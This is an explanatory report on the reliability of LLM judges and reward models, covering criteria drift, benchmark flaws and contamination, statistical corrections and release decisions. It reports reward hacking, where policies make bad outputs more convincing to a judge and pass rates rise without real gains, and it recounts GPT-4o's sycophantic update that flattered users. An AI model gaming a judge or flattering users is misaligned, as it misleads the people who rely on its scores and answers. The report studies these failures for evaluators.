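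Gao and colleagues calculate that each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same gain, so going from ten rounds to twenty helps only as much as going from one to two. Researchers have recently tried to refresh the reward model more often or with fewer resources.

A reward model fits best on the kinds of answer that dominate its training data. To make better use of old labels, *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives more weight to labelled answers that the current policy is more likely to write, retrains the reward model with these weights, and repeats this in stages. According to the paper, training without such a correction may miss the best policy even with unlimited data.

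Reweighting is limited by how many labels exist for the kinds of answer the policy now writes. Suppose one kind makes up 1% of 10,000 labelled answers but half of the policy's current output. Each of those labelled answers gets a weight of about 50, so half of the reward model's training depends on 100 labels. Reweighting can't correct for a new kind of answer that has no labels at all.

A second approach uses information from the policy itself. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) feeds the policy's hidden states (the numbers it computes internally while processing text) into the part of the reward model that produces the score. Only this part needs retraining each round, and the paper reports that the method adds little computation. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) updates the reward model at every step, using groups of answers the policy has just written.

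Updates without new human labels save labelling work, but they cannot correct a reward model that gives high scores to the wrong things. They may even reinforce the mistake, as in Zhou's self-play experiments, where the pass rate rose but accuracy did not.

New labels do not guarantee stable training either. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) describes a method that alternates between updating the reward model on new comparisons and updating the policy. The paper reports that earlier methods of this kind improved for a while and then collapsed. A small change to the policy's update rule prevented the collapse, while other remedies, such as a lower learning rate, reduced performance. A simulator made the comparisons in these experiments, so the results do not show how much human labelling the method would need.

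When the judge is a prompted model, developers can update its criteria. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) compares pairs of answers during training and adds criteria as new weaknesses appear. Some of these are meant to discourage gaming, such as one against listing too many things.

Each refresh also makes earlier rewards impossible to compare directly with later ones. A policy that earned 0.8 from the old judge and 0.7 from the new one may have got better or worse. To track progress across a refresh, developers have to re-score saved answers with the new judge, as in the example of the two releases.

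### Graders who change their minds

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found that people often work out what they want while grading, whereas all these methods assume that they know from the start. The researchers asked nine practitioners to build automatic checks for a model that identified and described up to three well-known names in each of 100 tweets. The participants used EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades, and selects the checks that best match the grades.

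Shankar and colleagues observed two forms of what they call criteria drift. Participants added criteria when they met new kinds of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing criteria to suit the model's behaviour. Two of them at first rejected any answer that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing more answers, they wanted to accept those in which most items were proper nouns.

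This apparently small revision could change a score substantially. Suppose every answer has three items, and each has a 90% chance of being a proper noun, independently of the others. Then 73% of answers pass under the first version of the criterion and 97% pass under the second.

Early grades also affected later ones. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output that seemed acceptable, to stay consistent with earlier grades. So labels from a single session can mix two standards, and a judge tuned to match them will learn that mixture.

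The sessions allowed at most 40 minutes with the tool, so criteria might settle with more time. Shankar and colleagues doubt it, because the revisions depended on the particular outputs. If they are right, any change of model or prompt can restart the drift, and people may have to re-grade old outputs. The study was small and did not follow anyone into deployment, so it shows that criteria drift occurs but not how often it changes a decision.

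A later paper, *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), found the same behaviour. People who had seen outputs were more inclined to add criteria about formatting and readability, and the paper asks whether this is a real change of standard or overfitting to the examples at hand. A grader who notices an important kind of failure has improved the standard, but one who relaxes a rule because the model keeps breaking it may have lowered the standard to fit the model. Trying the revised criteria on outputs from a different system, or asking users whether they agree with them, could help tell these cases apart.

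*RubricCraft* (2026) deliberately derives its criteria from differences between attempted solutions. Such criteria could be consistent with one another and still be wrong, so its evaluation relies on outside measures of quality.

After people revise a standard, they still have to get the judge to apply it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of criteria for 1,000 health conversations, without changing the conversations or the answers. A judge that followed the criteria would have reversed its verdict every time, but the verdict reversed in only 16.8% of the tests with Gemma and 32.2% of those with Llama. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been faulty even though the researchers checked them for quality. Even so, a team that edits its judge's instructions should confirm that the verdicts have changed.

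A new standard also makes an anchor set's labels out of date. A judge that correctly follows the new criteria will then disagree with the old labels and appear, on the test, to have got worse. Li therefore recommends relabelling the anchors periodically.

### Benchmark scores that OpenAI withdrew

Public benchmark scores can also go stale, and by then many people may have acted on them. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems that OpenAI released in August 2024, after engineers had removed faulty problems from an earlier collection. The judge is a program rather than a model, since automatic tests decide whether a solution passes. The scores became a standard part of model announcements, and OpenAI used such results to track progress under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities.

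In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark. Engineers had reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a detail that the problem never mentioned. For example, one test rejected correct programs that did not contain a function named "get_annotation".

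The 59.4% flaw rate applies only to problems chosen because a model had trouble with them. That is about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the whole set. These flaws mattered less when models failed most of the problems. But by early 2026 the best score was 80.9%, which left about 95 problems unsolved, so many of the remaining failures probably reflected bad tests rather than weak models.

The second problem was that models had seen the answers, which changed what a pass meant even though the tests had stayed the same. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview could reproduce parts of the official solutions or the exact wording of some problems. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which accounted for 6 percentage points of its score on the full set.

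OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks for closer review. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents supervised by researchers judged 200 of these tasks to be broken, while human engineers judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken overall.

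Some tests were too strict and rejected correct programs, while others had gaps and accepted incomplete ones. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passed every sound task and no others would score 70%. A score of 80.3% must therefore include passes on at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of those solutions may be good, but it is impossible to tell which from the score alone.

These faults were found only later, but they were already present when OpenAI first recommended the benchmark, so its scores had been unreliable from the start rather than becoming so over time. OpenAI writes that such results inform its deployment and safety decisions, but does not say whether it reconsidered any decision after either audit.

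### What to store with a score

Teams should store each score with enough detail for a later reader to check whether any of the four causes applies. For the judge, they should record the exact model version, prompt, criteria, settings and pass mark, and the version of the software that reads its verdicts. For the system, they should record the model, prompt and tools, and whether the same judge was used to train it or select its outputs. They should also record which inputs they used, how and when they sampled them, and who set the standard.

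The software around a model belongs in the record too. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks, reports a major upgrade of this software in February 2026 on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, and it uses only 484 of the 500 problems. Two scores for the same model may therefore differ because of the software or the selection of problems.

The most useful records to keep are the outputs and the verdict on each one. They let a team apply a new judge to an old release, which it can't do with only an average score.

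| What happened | What stays usable | What the team has to redo |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's model or prompt changed | Outputs and human labels | Re-score old and new outputs with the new judge and reset the anchor baseline |
| A new release or a further stage of training | Inputs and human labels | Score new outputs and have people check a sample of them |
| The mix of inputs shifted | Scores for each type of input, if the types themselves are unchanged | Draw a new sample and check the judge on unfamiliar types |
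| People revised the criteria | Inputs and outputs | Relabel the anchors, confirm that the judge follows the new criteria, and re-score |
| Test answers leaked into training data, or an audit found faulty tests | Unaffected items, if the team can identify them | Withdraw the score and review decisions that relied on it |

A score from a judge behind an API also needs an expiry date, because the provider may change the model without notice. The evidence does not support a particular number of weeks, but a reasonable rule is that a score expires if nobody has run an anchor check since the last decision that relied on it. The check must include enough anchors to detect a change large enough to reverse the next decision.

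## Estimating true quality from a faulty judge's scores

A judge's pass rate can be wrong because the judge accepts some bad outputs and rejects some good ones. A team that knows how often each error occurs can estimate the true share of good outputs from the pass rate. To measure these error rates, people have to label a sample of outputs, often a few hundred. The estimate holds only for the kind of output they labelled, and optimising against the judge changes the outputs, which can make the estimate badly wrong.

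### Correcting a pass rate

Let θ be true quality, here the share of outputs that are good, and p the share that the judge passes. TPR is the share of good outputs the judge accepts, and FPR is again the false-acceptance rate. In this notation, the earlier formula for the pass rate is

p = θ·TPR + (1 − θ)·FPR.

Subtracting FPR from both sides leaves p − FPR = θ(TPR − FPR), and therefore

θ = (p − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

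Suppose a judge accepts 90% of good outputs, 30% of bad ones, and 72% of a system's outputs overall. The estimated true share of good outputs is (0.72 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30), or 0.70. Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that act as judges.

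The error is only two points here, but its size depends on the system's true quality. With this judge, a system with 40% good outputs would score 54%, and one with 95% would score 87%. False passes and false fails cancel out only when 75% of outputs are good. The judge also understates every improvement, since a 10-point gain in true quality raises the pass rate by only 6 points. The factor of 0.6 is TPR − FPR, the same quantity J that determines how fast a policy learns from a judge with random errors.

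### An interval that counts all the uncertainty

The error rates come from a sample too, so they are uncertain. If the judge scores n outputs, and people separately label m₁ good and m₀ bad ones, the variance of the estimate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + θ²·TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR − FPR)².

The first term reflects uncertainty in the pass rate, and the other two reflect uncertainty in the error rates. A 95% interval extends 1.96 times the square root of the variance on either side of the estimate. Lee and colleagues also add a few imaginary successes and failures to each count, which makes the interval more reliable in small samples.

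With 1,000 scored outputs and 200 labelled ones (140 good, 60 bad), the estimate for the example is 70% ± 9.4 points. Leaving out the uncertainty in the judge's error rates would give ± 4.6 points, which is far too narrow. Scoring more outputs helps little, because even an unlimited number would leave ± 8.2 points.

Dividing by (TPR − FPR)² makes the interval much wider for a weak judge. In the table, true quality is 70% and the sample sizes are the same throughout.

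| Good outputs accepted | Bad outputs accepted | Pass rate | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 69.5% | ± 5.2 |
| 90% | 30% | 72% | ± 9.4 |
| 80% | 40% | 68% | ± 16.5 |
| 70% | 50% | 64% | ± 35.9 |

Lee and colleagues simulated the judge in the second row 10,000 times at each of 21 levels of true quality, also with 1,000 scored outputs and 200 labels. Their interval contained the true value about 95% of the time at every level. An interval around the raw pass rate almost never contained it, except near the point where the two errors cancel.

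If the 200 labelled outputs are a random sample of the system's work, the team could ignore the judge and report the share that people approved, with a margin of ± 6.4 points. Only the judge in the first row of the table gives a smaller margin. Lee and colleagues derive the general condition for the correction to beat the labels alone. A judge that is equally accurate on good and bad outputs must be right at least 85% of the time to be able to meet it. At 90% accuracy, the judge meets it only if true quality lies between 17% and 83%. They tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two anonymous models' answers. None met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

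### Prediction-powered inference

A better use of a random sample is to combine the labels with the judge's verdicts. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a general method for doing this with any machine-learning system. For an average such as a pass rate, it has three steps:

- The judge scores every output.
- People label a random part of them.
- The team takes the judge's average on the unlabelled outputs and adds the average difference between human and judge on the labelled ones.

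Suppose the judge passes 72% of 10,000 unlabelled outputs, and people label 200 more with these results:

| | People: good | People: bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: pass | 132 | 17 | 149 |
| Judge: fail | 14 | 37 | 51 |
| Total | 146 | 54 | 200 |

People approved 73.0% of the sample and the judge passed 74.5%, so the average difference is −1.5 points and the estimate is 72.0 − 1.5 = 70.5%. This is lower than the 73.0% from the labels alone because the judge passed a slightly higher share of the labelled outputs than of the rest, which suggests that the sample was a little better than average.

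The margin is 1.96·√(v/200 + w/10,000), where v is the variance of the difference between the human label and the judge's verdict, and w is the variance of the judge's verdicts. The judge was wrong on 31 of the 200 outputs, so v is 31/200 − 0.015², or 0.155. The human labels alone have a variance of 0.73 × 0.27, or 0.197, which gives a margin of ± 6.2 points. Subtracting the judge's verdict reduces the margin to ± 5.5 points because it removes part of the variation between outputs.

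This works only if the judge makes few enough mistakes. If 90% of outputs are good, the labels alone have a variance of 0.09. A judge that errs on 10% of outputs, equally in both directions, gives a difference with variance 0.10, so using it makes the estimate slightly worse. *PPI++* (2023) removes this problem by giving the judge a weight λ that depends on how informative it is:

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on unlabelled outputs − judge's average on labelled outputs).

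With λ = 0 the judge has no influence, and λ = 1 gives the original method. The best λ is roughly the covariance between human and judge verdicts divided by the variance of the judge's verdicts. Here it is 0.60. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the error-rate correction is the same formula with λ = 1/(TPR − FPR), so all four estimates differ only in the weight they give the judge's verdicts.

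| Method | λ | Estimate | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 73.0% | ± 6.2 |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | 0.60 | 71.5% | ± 4.9 |
| Prediction-powered, original | 1 | 70.5% | ± 5.5 |
| Error-rate correction | 1.70 | 68.8% | ± 8.7 |

The tuned estimate is as precise as an estimate from 309 labels without a judge. It is the best of the four when there is a good random sample of the current system's outputs. With very few labels, the weight becomes unreliable and the advantage can disappear.

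### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no unbiased method can do better than the tuned estimate when the judge gives pass-or-fail verdicts and the labelled outputs are a random sample. However many outputs the judge scores, it can multiply the value of the labels by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the human and judge verdicts. In the sample of 200, ρ² is 0.36 and the limit is 1.56.

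Their main result is that if a judge agrees with people no more often than the evaluated model succeeds, ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can at most double the effective number of labels. A team that would need 1,000 labels without a judge still needs at least 500 with one.

A judge's rate of agreement with people does not, on its own, show how useful the judge is. If 90% of a model's outputs are good, a judge that passes everything agrees with people 90% of the time and saves no labels. Another judge with 90% agreement might make all its mistakes by rejecting good outputs, which would reduce the number of labels needed by a factor of 1.8. If it split its mistakes evenly between good and bad outputs, the factor would be 1.25.

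The limit matters most for new frontier models, because the available judges are often weaker than the model under test. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in many subjects, Dorner and colleagues found factors above two only when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. In many other cases the factor was well below two. The theorem does not depend on these models, which are now old.

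A judge can save more when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. If the judge makes only a quarter as many mistakes as the evaluated model, for instance, the limit on the savings factor rises from 2 to 8. Using the judge's confidence instead of a yes-or-no verdict also helped in the MMLU experiments, but the factor stayed below 2 when the evaluated model was stronger than the judge.

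### How optimisation breaks the correction

The error-rate correction seems to avoid this limit, because a team can measure TPR and FPR once and reuse them for later systems without new labels. This assumes that the judge still accepts the same share of good outputs, and of bad outputs, as it did before. Lee and colleagues show that the correction is sound if only the share of good outputs changes. In their simulations, true quality was 50% while the labelled set contained from 25% to 75% good outputs. The error-rate correction stayed unbiased and prediction-powered inference did not.

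Optimisation against the judge attacks exactly this assumption. Suppose true quality stays at 70%, but the system's bad outputs become more convincing and the judge now accepts 60% of them instead of 30%. The pass rate rises to 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.81. With the old error rates, the correction gives

(0.81 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.85.

The team estimates a gain of 15 points when there was no real gain. The raw pass rate rose by 9 points, and dividing by 0.6 turned that into 15. With the earlier sample sizes, the 95% interval runs from 76% to 94% and excludes the true value. Labelling more of the old outputs would narrow the interval without correcting the estimate.

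The false gain can be much larger. In Zhou's self-play experiment, correcting the final pass rate of 94% with the error rates from before training would give an accuracy of (0.94 − 0.651)/(0.964 − 0.651), or 92%, but the real accuracy was still about 20%.

Using labels from the new system corrects the estimate, since (0.81 − 0.60)/(0.90 − 0.60) is 0.70 again. But the judge is less useful than before, because the gap between its TPR and FPR has halved. With 200 new labels, the error-rate correction has a margin of ±19 points. Prediction-powered inference gives a smaller margin, but the judge now increases the effective number of labels by a factor of at most 1.14, compared with 1.6 before optimisation. An anchor set would not reveal these changes, because its old outputs have not become more convincing to the judge.

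### Error rates that differ between models

Even without optimisation, a judge's error rates on one model often don't hold for another. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, using two judges. The table shows Gemma's lead in percentage points.

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
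| Raw pass rates | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Correction, shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Correction, separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Both judges were much worse at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Using shared error rates turned a small lead into a large deficit, with intervals that excluded zero. Using separate error rates avoided this false certainty, but the intervals were at least about 100 points wide. Prediction-powered inference gave the right direction but overstated the lead, and three of its four intervals, across two label budgets and two judges, lay entirely above the true difference.

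Fiedler recommends measuring J (TPR − FPR) for each model and checking whether it differs. A clear difference rules out shared error rates, but failing to find one doesn't justify assuming them. On maths questions, J did not differ clearly between the two models, yet correcting with shared error rates put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind when the models were practically equal.

J can also stay the same while a judge becomes more lenient. If TPR rises from 0.80 to 0.90 and FPR from 0.30 to 0.40, J is 0.50 both times. At a true quality of 70%, the pass rate rises from 65% to 75%, and correcting it with the old rates gives an estimate of 90%. When Cai and colleagues added explanations to answers, their judges similarly accepted more of both the right and the wrong answers. A team should therefore compare TPR and FPR separately. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds both rates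 into a constrained maximum-likelihood estimate and lets them vary between parts of the data, which can help if the judge is weak in known areas.

### Why agreement and correlation can hide bias

A judge can agree with people equally often on two systems and still favour one of them, so the high overall agreement that teams often cite to justify a judge can hide a bias. Suppose 70% of system A's outputs are good and 80% of system B's, and the judge agrees with people on 90% of each. If all its mistakes on A are false acceptances and all its mistakes on B are false rejections, A scores 80% and B scores 70%, which reverses the true ten-point difference. Dorner and colleagues prove that at an agreement rate of r, the bias can be as large as 1 − r in either direction. Agreement alone can therefore guarantee the right order only for systems that differ by more than 2(1 − r), or 20 points in this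 example.

Such reversals are most likely when the judge is weaker than the systems it scores. For example, a judge might mark true-or-false answers by comparing them with its own. If a new model corrects mistakes that the judge also makes, each correction lowers the model's score because the new answer no longer matches the judge's.

Correlation can also miss a judge's bias for or against one system, because adding the same amount to all of that system's scores leaves the correlation within it unchanged. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives an example with simulated data. A developer adds style rules that make an assistant's feedback shorter and improve it by 1.5 points on a 25-point scale. The judge favours long text, so it scores the new version 0.08 points lower. The developer then labels 15 outputs from each version. The intraclass correlation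 between human and judge scores, which also accounts for differences in level, is high at 0.83. Yet prediction-powered inference on the same labels gives an estimated improvement of 1.43 points, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

Arawjo also simulated comparisons between equally good systems with biased judges. On rating scales, tests on the raw scores most often gave a false difference when agreement measures were between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers usually call almost perfect. A likely reason is that noise hides a judge's bias, so even a small bias can become statistically significant when the judge is consistent. For pass-or-fail verdicts, higher agreement reduced the risk, but in one setting with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, the tests still gave a false difference about 37% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

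### Turning scores into probabilities

To make a decision about a single output, such as whether to send it to a person for review, a team needs the probability that the output is good, given its score. Calibration estimates this probability from labelled outputs. The simplest method groups outputs by score and replaces each score with the share of its group that people approved. With few labels, fitting a smooth rising curve, such as a logistic curve, gives steadier estimates.

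A pass-or-fail judge sorts outputs into only two groups. In the original example, 72% of all outputs pass and 63% are good and pass, so an output that passes has an 87.5% chance of being good. The other 28% fail, including 7% that are good, so an output that fails has a 25% chance of being good.

Calibrated probabilities become wrong more easily than error rates, because they also depend on the share of outputs that are good. Suppose a later system produces only 50% good outputs and the judge's error rates have not changed. The pass rate falls to 60%, and averaging the old probabilities gives 0.60 × 0.875 + 0.40 × 0.25, or 62.5%. The error-rate correction gives the right answer of 50%. If the judge's error rates have changed as well, both methods fail. Calibration also cannot improve a judge's ability to tell good outputs from bad ones, and if a judge has no such ability, calibration gives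 every output the same probability.

### Planning a sample for a release

To make a release decision, a team needs to choose the quality it requires, the difference worth detecting, and the risks of error it will accept. Suppose a team requires 80% good outputs and expects the new version to reach 85%. It accepts a 5% chance of releasing a version with exactly 80% good outputs and wants an 80% chance of approving one with 85%. By a standard calculation, the team needs about 370 human labels if it doesn't use a judge. A judge with a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.30 reduces this to about 260, if it scores many more outputs than humans label. If optimisation has raised the false positive rate to 0.60, the team needs about 330 human labels.

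These numbers come from multiplying the labels needed without a judge by 1 − ρ². When the judge scores N outputs in total and people label n of them, Arawjo gives the effective sample size as

n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)).

At first, the team has to guess ρ² from earlier work, and it should guess low if it has optimised the system against the judge. Arawjo considers a judge worthwhile if ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if ρ² is below 0.2.

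Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels per system, with an absolute minimum of 15. These numbers are enough to keep the statistical method stable but too low for most release decisions. At 70% quality, an estimate from 30 labels alone has a margin of error of ±16 points, and adding a judge with ρ² = 0.4 reduces it only to about ±13.

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) corrects the limit instead of the score. In the example, a requirement that 80% of outputs be good becomes a required pass rate of 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.80, or 78%, plus a margin for uncertainty in the pass rate and the error rates. This is convenient for an automatic gate, but it needs up-to-date error rates just as much as correcting the score does. Once FPR has risen to 0.60, a system with only 60% good outputs also has a 78% pass rate.

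Comparing two releases takes more labels than checking one against a fixed limit, but labelling both on the same tasks reduces the number. To estimate a difference to within 3 percentage points at around 70% quality, a team would need about 1,800 labels for each release if the releases attempt separate tasks. If both attempt the same tasks and their results differ on 15% of them, about 640 tasks are enough, with one label per release on each task.

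How the team chooses which outputs to label matters as much as how many it labels. It should draw them at random from what the current system produces, and the people labelling them should not know which release produced which output. If the team adjusts the judge's prompt after seeing these labels, it needs a fresh sample, because the judge will look more accurate on the old one than it is. It also needs a fresh sample if it used the labels to choose among many candidate releases.

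An average can look good while hiding rare but serious failures, so these need a different plan. If people check 300 random outputs and find no such failure, the rate could still be as high as 1%, by the usual rule that the upper 95% limit is about 3/n. A judge can help people choose which outputs to check. Suppose it flags 200 of 10,000 outputs, and people check all 200 and find 60 serious failures. They also check 300 random unflagged outputs and find none. The failure rate across all 10,000 is then at least 0.6% and could be as high as about 1.6%, with all the remaining uncertainty coming from the unflagged outputs.

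## What wrong scores do to product decisions and to trust in teams

People who make product decisions rarely read the outputs behind a score. They see a number on a dashboard and use it to choose between versions, to approve or block a release, and to decide what to work on next. A faulty judge can lead them to the wrong choice in each case, and after a few bad decisions a team may stop using the score.

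There is much less evidence on how teams react than on training. A few studies offer direct evidence, from experiments with people who use model judgements or from observing a team at work. Most of the rest comes from practitioners describing their own work. Hospital alarms and unreliable software tests provide only analogies.

### How a score shapes a roadmap

If the judge is stricter with some kinds of output than others, a team that compares their scores to plan its roadmap can choose the wrong priority. Suppose an assistant answers search and billing questions, and 80% of its answers to each are good. The judge accepts 10% of bad answers in both areas, but it accepts 95% of good search answers and only 70% of good billing answers. Search then scores 78% and billing 58%, so the team spends the next quarter on billing, even though the billing answers were just as good as the search answers.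 If the engineers find a style of billing answer that the judge accepts as readily as search answers, the billing score rises by 20 points and the project looks like a success, although users have gained nothing.

A team may not know what to do even with an accurate score. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners who build products on language models, and 17 had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements. One team measured groundedness, meaning whether the customer's documents supported the product's answers. When a participant asked what the team would do about a score of 0.5, the best answer she got was that it would watch for trends. Nobody would say whether bad scores would lead the team to withdraw the product.

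Participants usually struggled because they could not tell whether a low score came from the prompt, the retrieved documents, the model or its settings. A faulty judge adds another possible cause. Only three of the 19 participants actively used model judges, so these accounts are about evaluating such products in general.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented release decision of this kind is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had changed the model's system prompt in response, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version.

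OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before the launch.

| Signal | Result before launch |
|---|---|
| Offline tests, especially of behaviour | Generally good |
| A/B tests, which gave the new version to a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off, and some were concerned about tone and style |
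| Tests for sycophancy | None in the release process |

OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update because of testers' subjective impressions, even though its test results were good. It launched the update, mainly because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The signals that favoured release included user feedback and A/B tests, so the case shows a team following a misleading measure, not just a faulty model judge. OpenAI does not say whether language models graded any of the offline tests. The account is direct evidence about one decision, but it comes only from the company that made that decision.

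The release test also overlapped with the training reward. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI lists the same ratings among the measures it uses in A/B tests. A model trained partly to earn thumbs-up ratings is likely to do well on a test that counts them. OpenAI does not draw this connection, but it acknowledges that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

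The company's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. A small shift in weights can have this effect. Suppose the main signal subtracts one point for flattery and the thumbs signal adds two. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, flattery lowers the model's score by 0.4 points. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, flattery raises the score by 0.2 points, so training starts to encourage it.

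OpenAI's two accounts emphasise different causes. The first, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out a few days before the other and blames too much attention to short-term feedback. It promises changes to training and system prompts, more weight on long-term satisfaction, more testing by users before launch, and more control for users over the model's personality. It does not mention the expert testers. The second account adds the launch decision and promises changes to the release process:

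- Problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality can now block a launch, even if A/B tests look good and the evidence is only qualitative.
- Spot checks by experts count for more in the final decision.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the release process.
- Some updates go first to users who volunteer to test them.

Hindsight makes the testers' warning look clearer than it was. OpenAI does not report how often testers felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out well, so we cannot tell from this case how much weight such a warning deserves.

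### Checking the judge against users

Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* (2026) describes using judges to screen proposed changes and an A/B test to decide what ships. Afterwards, the team runs the judge on data from the test to see whether the version the judge scored higher also did better with users. A mismatch is a reason to adjust the judge.

Spotify reports that about 12% of its A/B tests end with a shipped improvement. Suppose 12 of 100 proposed changes would succeed, and the judge passes 80% of those and 40% of the others. About 45 changes go on to testing, and 21% of them succeed. The team runs fewer than half as many tests but loses two or three good ideas, and it will not notice the loss unless it tests some of the changes the judge rejected.

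Spotify rolls back about 42% of launched experiments to prevent harm to a secondary measure, such as session length, crash rate or retention, and writes that no offline evaluation had flagged these problems. This is the company's own account, but it has long experience of running experiments, and the account suggests that judge scores miss much of what matters. Spotify gives no figures for how often its judges prefer the version that users respond to better.

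A team would need many experiments to measure how often the judge prefers the better version. If it did so in eight tests out of ten, its true success rate could be anywhere from 44% to 97%, and a judge that guessed at random would do at least as well about one time in 18.

Judges can also miss real progress. Spotify cites the coding company Qodo, whose evaluations showed no improvement with Opus 4.5 even though the model was substantially better at longer tasks. A team that relied on such a result would have kept the worse model.

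The GPT-4o case shows that user experiments aren't enough either. OpenAI's A/B tests looked at ratings, preferences and usage, and the company concluded that the tests lacked the right signals to reveal sycophancy. Spotify's secondary measures cover things that a change was not meant to improve, so they are harder to satisfy by accident, but they are still proxies. A flattering assistant might hold users' attention for some time, so good retention would not have ruled out sycophancy.

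### When people adopt the judge's view

One failure of trust is treating the measure as if it were the goal, which management researchers call surrogation. The term comes from work on managers and performance targets, so it is an analogy here. The GPT-4o launch resembles it only in part, since OpenAI noticed that the testers' judgments conflicted with the numbers and still chose to rely on the numbers.

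There is direct evidence of a related problem, automation bias, in which people accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran an experiment with 410 paid annotators, having published their hypotheses in advance. The annotators read excerpts from community conversations in New York and Boston and marked which of several themes each one contained. Some worked alone, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 70B, either as text or already highlighted in the form.

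Annotators took the suggestions so often that the distribution of labels changed significantly. They felt more confident but did not work faster. On the New York excerpts, they averaged 66 to 91 seconds per item with suggestions and 54 without, although some of the extra time may have gone to answering a question about the suggestions. When Schroeder and colleagues used the assisted labels as the gold standard, the models' measured performance rose significantly.

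A team that validates its judge by having people review the judge's verdicts can overestimate the judge's accuracy. Suppose people working alone would agree with the judge on 70% of outputs. If they see its verdict first and adopt it in half of the cases where they would have disagreed, measured agreement rises to 85%, though the judge is no better. Any correction that relies on these labels will underestimate the judge's errors.

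The experiment used crowdworkers and subjective themes on which people often disagreed even without assistance. Some suggestions may have improved the labels, and product specialists might be better at resisting the bad ones. Either way, the effect on measured agreement would be the same, because the labels would no longer be independent of the model.

*Project Kaleidoscope* (2026) describes an evaluation system designed to limit automation bias. Reviewers see the judge's suggested label but must select one from the full list instead of clicking to approve or reject. Evidence from Schroeder and colleagues suggests that this is a weak safeguard, because annotators who saw suggestions as text still followed the model even though they had to select every label themselves. Hiding the judge's verdict until the reviewer has recorded their own would be safer.

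### Why most alarms can be false

In the opposite failure, people ignore the judge because it has been wrong too often. A monitor can produce many false alarms even if its error rates look respectable. Suppose a team checks 100 runs of its product, 5 of which contain a real regression. If the monitor catches 80% of regressions and wrongly flags 10% of the sound runs, it raises 4 real alarms and 9.5 false ones, so only about 30% of its alarms are real.

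The table shows how this share changes if one feature of the example changes at a time.

| Change | Real alarms | False alarms | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 9.5 | 30% |
| Monitor catches every regression | 5 | 9.5 | 34% |
| False-alarm rate falls to 2% | 4 | 1.9 | 68% |
| 20 runs in 100 contain a regression | 16 | 8 | 67% |
| Alarm must recur on an independent second check | 3.2 | 0.95 | 77% |

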